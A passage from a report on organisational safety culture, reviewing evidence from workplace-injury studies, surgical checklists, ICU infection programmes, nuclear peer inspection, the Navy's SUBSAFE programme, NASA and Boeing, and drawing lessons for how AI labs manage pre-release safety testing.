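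- False assurance from past success treats the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. When a lab releases a model without incident, that seems to vindicate both the model and the tests, and it becomes harder to argue for stricter tests of the next, more capable model.
- Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way an organisation's division of labour stops information from reaching people who could act on it. In a lab, safety researchers, product teams and leaders work with different information and incentives, so a worrying test result may not affect the decision to release.
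- Independent oversight weakens as regulators come to trust and rely on the companies they supervise. AI labs largely judge themselves, and most of the expertise needed to judge them comes from building the models.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. Anyone can read a lab's safety framework and see that the lab sets its own thresholds. Finding out who has the burden of proof in a meeting about a release is much harder. Barkett and colleagues claim that this burden has shifted to those who want caution, and the works they cite for this include a 2014 book and a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race. Those works may explain why labs would feel pressure, but they cannot show what happens in a lab's meetings today.

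The choice of cases is also a problem. Barkett and colleagues picked three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the mechanisms work, "not how often they end in failure". Like most reviews of major accidents, the paper has no comparison group of organisations that escaped disaster, so we cannot infer from the presence of all four mechanisms in AI labs how likely a disaster is. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies in five industries, which found signs of the process in every one. But the review covered research that applied Vaughan's concept, so it is not a fair sample of organisations either.

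AI labs also have a less settled standard to depart from than NASA did. NASA's engineers began with a clear expectation that the rings would not burn, and anyone could measure the damage with a gauge. An AI lab writes its own rules, often while it is still learning what to test for. The engineer in the earlier example asked a model only two fifths of the required questions because the last three models had passed. If the next three also pass, her lab may rewrite the test plan to require only two fifths. An auditor who compares her log with the new plan will then find nothing wrong.

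A revision like that might also be sensible, if the lab had learned that the dropped questions were uninformative. Barkett and colleagues propose a way to distinguish learning from normalised deviance across many revisions of labs' safety policies. If a lab is learning, its changes should follow new information about safety, whereas under normalised deviance they should become more permissive and follow competitive events, such as a rival's release. The test is useful, but the leading labs release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a rival's launch. Researchers would have to check whether test results the lab already had supported its stated reasons for a change, and also count revisions that made the rules stricter.

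Barkett and colleagues concede that people in AI safety understand these dangers far better than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness is not enough while the organisation's structure stays the same, but admit that this claim is easier to assert than to verify.

### Earnings pressure and injuries

Researchers can study production pressure through earnings forecasts as well as disasters. Stock-market analysts publish forecasts of companies' earnings, and investors can punish even a narrow miss. For example, eBay's share price fell 22% after the company missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent per share. Firms that exactly meet or barely beat their forecasts are therefore more likely than others to have pushed hard to do so. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injuries at these firms with injuries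 at firms that missed or comfortably beat their forecasts.

The researchers used injury records that the US workplace safety regulator collected from individual sites, such as shops and factories. Their sample contained 35,350 yearly records from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011, excluding financial firms and regulated industries (Metroforensics, 2017). About one worker in 24 was injured at firms that just met or barely beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. That is a rate about 12% higher. After controlling for other differences between firms, their injury rate was 5% to 15% higher.

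Caskey and Ozel suggest two ways that the pressure reaches workers. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), they report that injuries at the firms under pressure rose with output per worker, which suggests that people were working faster or longer. Injuries also rose with cuts to discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision.

The comparison group makes two other explanations less likely. If busy, growing firms had more accidents, injury rates should also have been high at firms that comfortably beat their forecasts. If struggling firms neglected safety, rates should also have been high at firms that missed their forecasts. But Caskey and Ozel inferred that managers applied pressure and workers skipped safety steps from financial results, spending and output, without observing either directly. Firms that often just meet their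 forecasts may also differ in ways the study didn't control for.

However, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates. These firms also invested more in safety and were more likely to include safety clauses in their chief executives' pay contracts. The two findings are compatible, because analysts can expose poor management in general while their forecasts tempt managers to cut spending just before results are due. Both effects could apply to AI labs that list their shares on the stock market.

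The link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a firm's insurance costs more, and among firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. This pattern fits an amoral calculator, who would take fewer risks with workers when injuries cost more. Caskey and Ozel favour a different explanation, that these costs make managers less likely to forget safety when they are chasing a target. On either explanation, outside pressure reduced the harm without the firm's culture having to change first.

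## What happened when researchers tried to change safety norms?

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of attempts to prevent workplace accidents, found in searches that ended in July 2015. The studies tested 120 interventions, ranging from safety lectures to new machinery. None was designed to change safety culture, meaning a workplace's underlying assumptions. Eleven were designed to change safety climate or a work group's norms, usually by giving supervisors or workers feedback about safety.

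These eleven studies had modest and inconsistent results. Five were of low quality, and most of the better ones measured behaviour or survey answers instead of injuries. Dyreborg and colleagues found limited evidence that working through supervisors has a small to moderate effect, and limited evidence that setting safety goals for whole groups has no short-term effect. The most successful studies came from Dov Zohar of the Technion in Israel, who also explained most clearly how such an intervention is supposed to work.

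### Changing what supervisors talk about

Safety glasses are a nuisance every day, and the injury they prevent may never happen. A worker who leaves them off is immediately more comfortable, and after each uneventful day he is more convinced that he didn't need them. Zohar's remedy is to reward precautions just as immediately, with the supervisor's attention and approval. Supervisors influence workers even when they aren't discussing rules. In conference slides, Zohar (2014) contrasts "Take a break if you're tired" with "This job must be completed on time". Workers who hear only the second kind of remark will conclude that speed matters more than safety, whatever the company's policy is.

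*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) tested this idea at a metal-processing plant. Researchers repeatedly asked workers about their latest conversation with their supervisor. Each week they told the supervisors of 18 work groups how often safety had come up. The supervisors' managers saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety was a high priority. The supervisors of 18 other groups received no feedback.

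Safety came up in 9% of conversations at the start, and this rose to an average of 58% in the groups whose supervisors received feedback. Minor injuries fell and safety climate scores improved in these groups, while the other groups did not change. Dyreborg and colleagues calculate an odds ratio of 0.25, meaning the odds of a minor injury were a quarter of those in the comparison groups. With so few groups, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.58. Zohar also assigned the groups only "quasi-randomly". This is still the only one of the better climate studies in the review that counted injuries.

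*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) then tested the method at an oil refinery and two food factories, this time without comparison groups. Observers recorded how often workers broke a few important safety rules during two months of normal work, three months of feedback and the four months after that. In the section of the refinery that handled flammable liquids, workers had been breaking rules on electrical grounding and restricted paths about 20% of the time, even though a fire could have spread to a nearby oil storage farm. By the end of the feedback, they almost never broke them. After the feedback stopped, supervisors still talked about safety more often than they had before it began, in about 70% of conversations, up from 50%.

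Workers at the second food factory, a dairy, improved less. They were supposed to keep doors shut, so anyone pushing a cart had to stop twice, once to open the door and once to close it. Many jammed the doors open instead, and at the end they were still doing so about 40% of the time. Zohar and Luria think compliance with this rule improved least because the rule slowed people down the most. This is discouraging for AI labs, where the rules that matter most can delay a release by days or weeks.

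These two studies changed incentives as well as norms. At the refinery and the food factories, managers compared their supervisors with one another, told them every two weeks whether they approved of their scores, and set goals for the next fortnight. The dairy's managers put less punitive pressure on supervisors than managers at the other plants, which could also explain why it improved less. (It had only recently hired a safety officer, and its supervisors were trying to improve product quality at the same time.)

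### A randomised trial with private feedback

Zohar and Polachek (2014) removed most of this pressure from above in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*. Senior managers supported the project, but the researchers kept each supervisor's results confidential. They worked with 26 teams at a factory that made sections of large metal structures, and randomly chose 13 supervisors to receive feedback. One was about to retire and refused, so the researchers replaced his team with another chosen at random.

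Students telephoned seven to nine workers in every team and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to their supervisor when they last spoke with him. In two meetings of 30 to 45 minutes each, held six weeks apart, each of the 13 supervisors saw his team's average answers on a bar chart and chose a target for each bar. The graduate students who ran the meetings had about an hour's training and gave no advice on what targets to choose.

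By the second round of calls, workers in these teams thought their supervisors cared more about safety and less about speed. Six to eight weeks after the programme ended, their safety climate scores had risen from 3.3 to 3.9 on a five-point scale, while scores in the comparison teams had risen from 3.2 to 3.3. Workers in both groups also reported following safety rules more, but the increase was smaller in the comparison teams.

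The climate scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The survey asked workers, for example, whether their supervisor checks that they obey safety rules, so a supervisor who had started to talk about safety would score higher even if his team worked exactly as before. Workplace inspections are a better test. Two outside consultants, who did not know which teams were in which group, rated how well each team managed the hazards it could control, such as those from hand tools and flammable materials. On a ten-point scale, ratings rose from 6.0 to 7.8 for teams whose supervisors had received feedback and fell from 6.2 to 6.1 for the others.

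This is the best evidence so far that changing what managers say can make people work more safely, without new penalties or equipment. But it comes from one factory, and Zohar and Polachek reported neither injuries nor output. If the teams became safer by working more slowly, the factory's managers might not have tolerated the slowdown for long. At least one published figure must also be wrong, because the average score for messages about teamwork was 0.77 on a scale that starts at 1. The error does not affect the inspections, but it is a reason to be careful with the telephone results.

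### Attempts by other researchers

Researchers outside Zohar's group have had less success. Pete Kines, who also co-wrote the 2022 review, led two of the eleven studies. In the first, construction foremen received feedback every two weeks for 26 weeks on how they talked to their workers about safety. According to Dyreborg and colleagues, only one aspect of safety climate improved, and only in one of the two groups that received feedback. In the second, Kines's team coached managers at six metalworking sites and held meetings between managers and workers. Six of eight survey measures improved at these sites, but seven improved at the eight comparison sites, which had no programme. Without the comparison sites, the programme would have looked like a success. The improvements at the refinery and the food factories could also have happened without their programmes, although they were much larger.

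A Swedish study of telephone-company drivers had better results. Groups of 8 to 15 drivers met three times, for about an hour each time, to discuss road safety problems and what to do about them. Fellow drivers led the meetings, and the company agreed to follow up on the groups' suggestions. The drivers' odds of a road accident were about half those of a comparison group (odds ratio 0.53). Dyreborg and colleagues classify this as an attempt to change attitudes, but drivers agreeing as a group on how they will drive is close to what most people mean by building a norm.

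The same study tested incentives on other drivers. Each group began the year with a sum of money, lost some whenever a member had an accident, and could spend the rest on something like a party or a trip. Accidents also fell in these groups (odds ratio 0.72), but the estimates are too imprecise to show that discussion worked better than money. Drivers may have hidden small accidents to keep more of the money, and the reviewers suspect that the discussions also affected reporting. An AI lab that rewarded teams for having few safety incidents would run the same risk of underreporting.

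Later research has not settled the matter. In *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn studied 520 employees of five health-care organisations. Employees who took part in a safety programme and those in a control group had similar climate and behaviour scores beforehand, but participants scored higher afterwards. Among participants, scores were highest for those who thought their supervisor supported the programme and who had seen their working procedures improve. But employees who liked the programme may have given higher ratings to everything. In *Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Support Young Workers' Safety*, Sundstrup, Seeberg and colleagues (2024) searched for studies published between 2007 and 2022 on workers under 30. They found too little evidence to recommend any approach, and few studies that tried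 to change a group or organisation instead of its individual members.

### Taking the decision away

Dyreborg and colleagues found much stronger effects when engineers removed a hazard or put a barrier between it and the worker. In controlled studies of safeguards that work without anyone deciding to use them, the odds of an injury or hazardous exposure were about a third of those without the safeguard (odds ratio 0.31). For example, when logging companies in West Virginia replaced some chainsaw work with tree-cutting machines, the odds of injury fell to about a quarter of those at other companies.

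Needles designed not to prick staff reduced injuries more when staff could no longer choose the old ones. In two studies, hospitals trained their staff to use the new devices and then took the old ones away. Needlestick injuries fell by 80% in one and 51% in the other. A hospital in Texas introduced safer syringes but left the old ones available, and injuries fell by only 22%. At one medical centre, few staff used the equipment provided for lifting patients, and injuries did not fall.

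The evidence for removing choice is not completely consistent. In studies that tracked injuries over time without a control group, safeguards that staff had to activate did about as well as automatic ones, though the estimate for staff-activated safeguards was much less certain. These figures are also hard to compare with Zohar's, because a safer needle has to prevent only one kind of injury, with a known cause, while a supervisor who talks about safety is supposed to prevent all kinds. Zohar's trial at the metal-processing plant had an effect as large as those in the best engineering studies, but nobody has repeated that result for injuries.

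An AI lab could remove the choice to skip required tests by having its release software block any model that has not finished them. This would stop the engineer who asked only two fifths of the questions, if managers could not waive the block as easily as Mulloy waived NASA's launch constraint. It would not make the tired reviewer read the ninety-page report or catch a danger that nobody had thought to test for. In both cases, the lab would still depend on people who look for problems without being forced to.

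### Surgical checklists and box-ticking

Surgical checklists are partly an engineering measure and partly an attempt to change norms. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are simple technical steps, such as confirming that the patient has had antibiotics. Others are meant to change how people work together. For instance, everyone introduces themselves by name, partly so that a nurse will find it easier to speak up later. Hospitals can require staff to use the checklist but can't easily make them take it seriously.

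*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied the introduction of a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. It compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the change with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Many hospitals and governments then adopted the checklist.

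From 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical safety checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes could easily be due to chance. If the checklist had cut deaths by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, Ontario's death rate would have fallen to about 0.38%, a drop the study was large enough to rule out.

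One explanation for the difference is that the original result was misleading. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015), a Norwegian trial, makes it less likely that this explains everything. The trial introduced the checklist in several surgical specialties in random order and used those still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, although the drop in deaths could be due to chance.

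The starting risk also matters. The Norwegian hospitals recorded complications in about one patient in five, while the rate in Ontario was below one in 25. Many Ontario patients had minor operations, and their hospitals may already have been following most of the steps on the checklist. Part of the gap also exists because Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which miss many milder complications.

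The remaining explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without fully carrying out the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but nobody verified how they used it. Observers elsewhere have found large gaps between what the form records and what staff do. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist in UK operating theatres* (Pickering et al., 2013) observed almost 300 operations. Teams attempted the check before the first cut in nearly nine out of ten operations, but shared all the required information in only about half of those checks. They attempted the final check in fewer than one in ten operations.

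Actually using a checklist also seems to go with better results. *Effects of the introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on in-hospital mortality* (Van Klei and colleagues, 2012) found that at a Dutch hospital, when staff completed the whole checklist, patients' odds of dying were less than half what they had been before it was introduced. When staff completed only part of it, there was no significant improvement. But teams probably find it easier to finish a checklist when an operation is going well, and an emergency that endangers the patient may also keep them from finishing it.

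A procedure can apparently prevent harm without a measurable change in culture first, which counts against the strict reading of Manheim's argument. A follow-up survey at the eight hospitals found that staff attitudes to teamwork and safety had improved by only a tenth of a point on a five-point scale after the checklist was introduced. Complications fell most at the hospitals where attitudes had improved most, but eight hospitals are too few to show much, and staff may have come to like the checklist because their patients were doing better. A separate study by Haugen's team at one of the Norwegian hospitals found that the checklist had only a limited effect on safety culture. The Ontario result is closer to what Manheim would predict, since the rule may have made hospitals report using a checklist without ensuring that they used it properly.

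### Why Michigan's success was hard to repeat

*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme in more than a hundred intensive-care units, mostly in Michigan. Between 2004 and 2005, the units tried to reduce bloodstream infections caused by catheters in large veins. Doctors had to follow five precautions, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with a particular antiseptic. Each unit kept the necessary supplies together on a cart, and except in emergencies, staff stopped any doctor who skipped a precaution. Staff also received regular reports of their unit's infection rate, and the programme tried to improve each unit's safety culture.

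Within 18 months, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4. A follow-up study found the rate was still low after three years. There was no control group, and because the units changed their supplies, rules and culture together, it is unclear from the figures which change mattered.

England copied the programme between 2009 and 2011 under the name Matching Michigan. Bion and colleagues (2013), in *"Matching Michigan"*, report that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.5 per 1,000 catheter days. Something other than the programme was probably responsible for much of the improvement. The units joined in stages, and infections did not start to fall faster after staff received the training. Infections that patients had caught before they reached intensive care also fell, and England had been running national campaigns against hospital infections for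 years.

Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues studied both programmes to explain the different results. In *Explaining Michigan* (2011), they argue that the American programme persuaded doctors and nurses that they could solve the problem of infections, which many had thought unavoidable in intensive care. Units joined partly because others had and they didn't want to look bad by comparison. The leaders were clinicians the staff respected, but they also insisted on data and were willing to put pressure on units that fell behind.

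For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods and colleagues observed and interviewed staff in 19 English units. Many staff saw the programme as one more government demand after years of infection targets, and some thought they were already doing what it required. They developed little of Michigan's sense of a shared professional project, even though the technical advice was much the same. This is a plausible account of why the norm took hold in Michigan and not in England, but Dixon-Woods and colleagues already knew both programmes' results when they wrote it. England also had less room to improve, because its starting infection rate was half of Michigan's.

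The English experience suggests that staff at an AI lab may treat a safety programme as a formality if it comes from outside after several similar ones. A programme led by researchers whom their colleagues respect might do better. Neither study suggests that respect would be enough on its own, since Michigan's leaders also measured results and allowed staff to stop a doctor mid-procedure.

### How long does a new norm last?

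Most of these studies ended too soon to show whether the changes lasted. Zohar and Luria followed their three plants for four months after the feedback stopped. Zohar and Polachek planned to return to their factory after a year but had to cancel when its ownership changed. They report from casual conversations that the effect seemed to have lasted for at least some participants, which is weak evidence. The longest success among these attempts was Michigan's, which lasted three years, and its units kept measuring their infections throughout.

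Zohar and Polachek do not expect a better safety climate to maintain itself, because their theory is that workers follow safety rules only as long as their supervisors treat safety as a priority. If that is right, their trial shows that managers can change workers' behaviour within about three months, but not that the new behaviour becomes a habit that survives a change of manager or a new deadline. The same limit applies to the change that Pierce and Snyder saw in emissions inspectors.

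Zohar and Polachek mention that their factory had heavy work demands during the trial, which is one hint that such changes can withstand pressure. But none of these researchers tested whether a new norm holds when the organisation would lose something large by following it, such as an important contract. An AI lab could run a similar trial on its own teams at little cost by asking engineers what their managers last said about a required test and then checking whether the test was complete. To learn whether the norm had lasted, it would need to keep checking through at least one product launch.

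## Have organisations rebuilt their safety culture after a disaster?

Trials of new safety norms rarely follow people for more than a few months. Organisations that tried to reform after a disaster have much longer records, and they had to keep up their reforms under real deadlines and budgets. These records are hard to interpret because they have no comparison group, and disasters are so rare that an unreformed organisation may also go decades without one. The best-known American attempts are those of the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, the Navy after it lost the submarine Thresher, NASA after it lost the space shuttle Columbia, and Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes.

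### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's panel on the accident recommended a new industry body to raise standards, according to Claims Journal (2010). By the end of that year, the owners of US nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects every nuclear plant in the country, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls INPO unique because the companies that oversee it have also given it ample authority to press them to change.

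INPO has no legal powers, so it relies on embarrassment and financial pressure. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, credits its success partly to the numerical grades it gives plants and to the involvement of chief executives, who attend inspection debriefings and an INPO conference. Its reports are confidential, but if managers do not fix a problem, INPO can take it to the company's board. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown or a change of executives, and a plant's grade affects what it pays for insurance. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

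No American power reactor has melted down since. The plants also run much more reliably. They have produced about 90% of their maximum output since the early 2000s, up from less than 60% in 1980. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative gives most of the credit to the plants' staff, and some to the industry's insurer and research institute.

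The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO's effect is hard to separate from the regulator's. In 2010, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, and the commission's co-chairman said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

Financial incentives are another possible explanation. On his blog, Jack Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made plant owners notice the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law under which they all help to pay for an accident at any one plant. Each owner therefore had a financial reason to police the others, and a plant outside INPO would have found it almost impossible to get insurance. A reactor also earns nothing during an unplanned shutdown, so careful operation paid for itself. Owners might have accepted inspections for the money alone, whatever they thought about safety.

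### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in its steel lid. Boric acid had leaked from cracked nozzles and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water, and it was not designed to do so.

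The corrosion had been going on for at least four years. Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid during earlier refuelling shutdowns and left some there. Rust clogged air filters in the reactor building so quickly that at one stage staff were changing them every other day. They treated this as a maintenance chore, much as NASA's engineers had become used to burnt O-rings.

INPO visited plants about every two years, and the NRC had inspectors permanently on site at Davis-Besse. In 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC wanted Davis-Besse to check its own by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had made this decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. In 2006, the plant's operator admitted that employees had made false statements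 to the NRC about the condition of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million.

Both INPO and the NRC responded by paying more attention to culture. INPO's staff helped an industry group write INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. The NRC kept the reactor shut for two years, then required yearly outside assessments of the plant, including its safety culture.

Davis-Besse shows that people at a plant can get used to a serious danger and mislead inspectors about it even when peer inspections, insurance costs and a regulator with legal powers are all in place. It was one plant out of more than sixty, so it does not show that the reforms after Three Mile Island had failed in general.

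### What the Navy changed after the Thresher

On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. The exact cause is unknown. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan told a congressional committee that the Navy thinks a pipe joint burst and flooded the engine room (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). The Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. During her last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. They found that 14% were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 weak joints.

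The Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE less than two months later. It covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or bring it back to the surface in an emergency. For every piece of work on those parts, somebody has to sign a record of what was done and how it was tested, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. The Navy will not certify a submarine without them, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

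SUBSAFE also divides authority among three independent offices. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards and decides on waivers, and a safety office carries out audits. Each can stop a certification until the problem is resolved. Unlike Mulloy at NASA, the programme manager, who has to deliver the submarine, cannot waive a technical requirement.

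The Navy also tries to shape attitudes. In compulsory annual training, staff watch a video about the Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the forty years after that, it lost only the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. Sullivan says the Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified and that the programme would probably not have saved her. *Unsafe at any AUC* counts her as covered by SUBSAFE and blames the Navy for cutting safety work from her overhaul to get her back to sea. Both accounts could be right if the Navy put off the work she needed for certification. In that case, her loss would be weaker evidence about SUBSAFE's methods than about the Navy's willingness to apply them when it needed ships. According to NAVSEA, the Navy command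 that runs SUBSAFE, no certified submarine has ever sunk.

The loss record is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the sixteen submarines were primitive boats from before the Second World War. Between the end of that war and SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three in accidents. The Cochino had a battery explosion and a fire, and the Stickleback sank after a collision. SUBSAFE isn't designed to prevent either kind of accident. Only the third, the Thresher, was the kind of loss that SUBSAFE addresses. One such loss in eighteen years followed by none in forty is encouraging, but better designs or luck could also explain it.

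What happened in the 1980s is more informative. Audits by a new safety office found discrepancies in SUBSAFE work, and several certified parts failed. The Navy asked a group of senior experts to investigate, with more urgency after the loss of Challenger. They found complacency "fostered by past success", and people who had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. After two decades of strict rules and no losses of certified submarines, the Navy's staff had started to drift as NASA's had. The difference is that the Navy had independent auditors who noticed, and it acted on what they found before a submarine sank. (Sullivan was describing his own organisation's programme, but he had little reason to invent its lapses.)

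### NASA after Columbia

NASA was studying SUBSAFE when it lost its second shuttle. Its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) on the Navy's methods came out on 20 December. Six weeks later, Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of foam from the fuel tank had made a hole in the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept these strikes without enough engineering evidence that they were safe.

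The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle. The board rejected NASA's initial claim that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". NASA's safety staff had often accepted serious risks without proper analysis and raised too few objections to act as a check.

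After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA set one up in 1986, but its head did not have direct authority, and safety staff at the space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to judge. Government auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990. A review in 1999 found that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify more risk. In 2002, a task force suggested that no shuttle should launch without the agreement of an independent safety office. NASA never centralised the funding, and in 2003 it still had no safety office that could stop a launch. Its reforms after Challenger are therefore poor evidence that independent safety offices don't work.

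NASA next tried to change its culture directly by hiring a consultancy, Behavioral Science Technology (BST), in February 2004 on a five-year contract worth up to $10 million. CBS News' *NASA Workers Afraid To Speak Up* reports that BST's first survey found staff committed to safety in principle but not fully comfortable raising concerns with managers. SpaceNews' *BST project leaders discuss their new NASA report/survey* reports that BST later announced "solid, measurable progress", but NASA was paying the firm to produce that progress.

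Mike Griffin became NASA's administrator in April 2005 and ended BST's culture change contract within three months. ISHN's *NASA pulls plug on culture change contract* (2005) reports that BST had not yet reached most of NASA's staff, and that its work with safety managers and shuttle inspectors at the Kennedy Space Center was about half finished. Griffin's spokesman said NASA could do much of the work itself.

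NASA kept some of the other changes longer. The team that managed shuttle missions began intensive training, and its members had to renew their certification every year. NASA's ASK Magazine (2013) presents this team as a success, but warns that without continued effort the agency would probably drift back to its old behaviour, as it had after Challenger.

The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, and every crew returned safely. This is weak evidence that safety improved. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three. NASA had also begun to inspect the heat shield in orbit, which would have reduced the risk even if nobody's attitude had changed.

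### The Starliner test flight

In June 2024, two astronauts flew to the International Space Station in Starliner, a capsule Boeing built for NASA. Five thrusters failed on the way in, and the capsule could not move forward to dock until the team had recovered four of them. Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier, uncrewed flights. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that NASA's investigation found the agency had accepted the risk of further failures without resolving the underlying heat problem.

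The investigators interviewed 66 people about how NASA and Boeing decided whether the astronauts should return in Starliner. Some felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Lund had said that the same reversal happened on the night before Challenger's launch. One interviewee said that opposing the majority felt like "pushing a rock uphill", and several described shouting in meetings. The programme had also been under sustained production pressure. It had been within six months of a scheduled launch for 41 of the 60 months before the flight.

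NASA acknowledged in February 2026 that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions about the Starliner flight, which it classed as its most serious kind of mishap. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) writes that many of the problems he and his colleagues found in their research on the Columbia disaster seem to have recurred.

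The resemblance does not prove that NASA improved after Columbia and then relapsed. The shuttle programme had ended 13 years earlier, and Starliner belonged to a newer programme that deliberately left much of the engineering to contractors. NASA's investigators named that hands-off approach as a root cause. The outcome was also better. NASA sent Starliner home empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. The investigators found that crew safety had been the main subject of discussion throughout the mission, although some staff thought it should have been more central, according to Scientific American. Those who objected had an unpleasant time, but unlike Boisjoly, they got the more cautious decision.

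### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated some of its safety checks to Boeing employees, who could face pressure from Boeing's managers. After the crashes, Boeing changed who managed these employees and introduced a safety management system, a set of formal procedures for finding and controlling hazards. It also adopted the psychologist James Reason's model of safety culture, which includes encouraging people to report problems and treating them fairly when they do.

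In 2020, Congress ordered an outside review, whose findings appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (February 2024). The review panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, used seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. It found that Boeing's written procedures matched international standards, but were complex and changed so often that employees were confused about their own roles. It also found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. The reorganisation had made it harder for managers to punish the employees who checked aircraft for the FAA, but managers could still punish them through their pay or their ranking for temporary layoffs.

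On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a plug covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, though nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing's workers had removed the plug to repair some rivets and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check for the bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had not given its workers enough training, guidance and oversight to follow its process for removing parts. Boeing's rules required a record of the removal, as the Navy's do under SUBSAFE, but Boeing was still able to deliver the aircraft without one.

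In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepts all 53 of the panel's recommendations. The FAA's actions in September 2025 were mixed. It proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a person who checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 MAX which that person had judged not to meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. But the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for its airliners, a power it had withdrawn for the 737 MAX in 2019.

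Boeing's culture may have improved since the door-plug accident, but these actions are not enough to show it. The alleged violations came before most of the reforms, and the FAA's decision to return some powers is only indirect evidence about how Boeing's staff behave. Culture may not explain all the defects either, because Boeing had lost many experienced workers during the pandemic.

### Did culture or structure make the difference?

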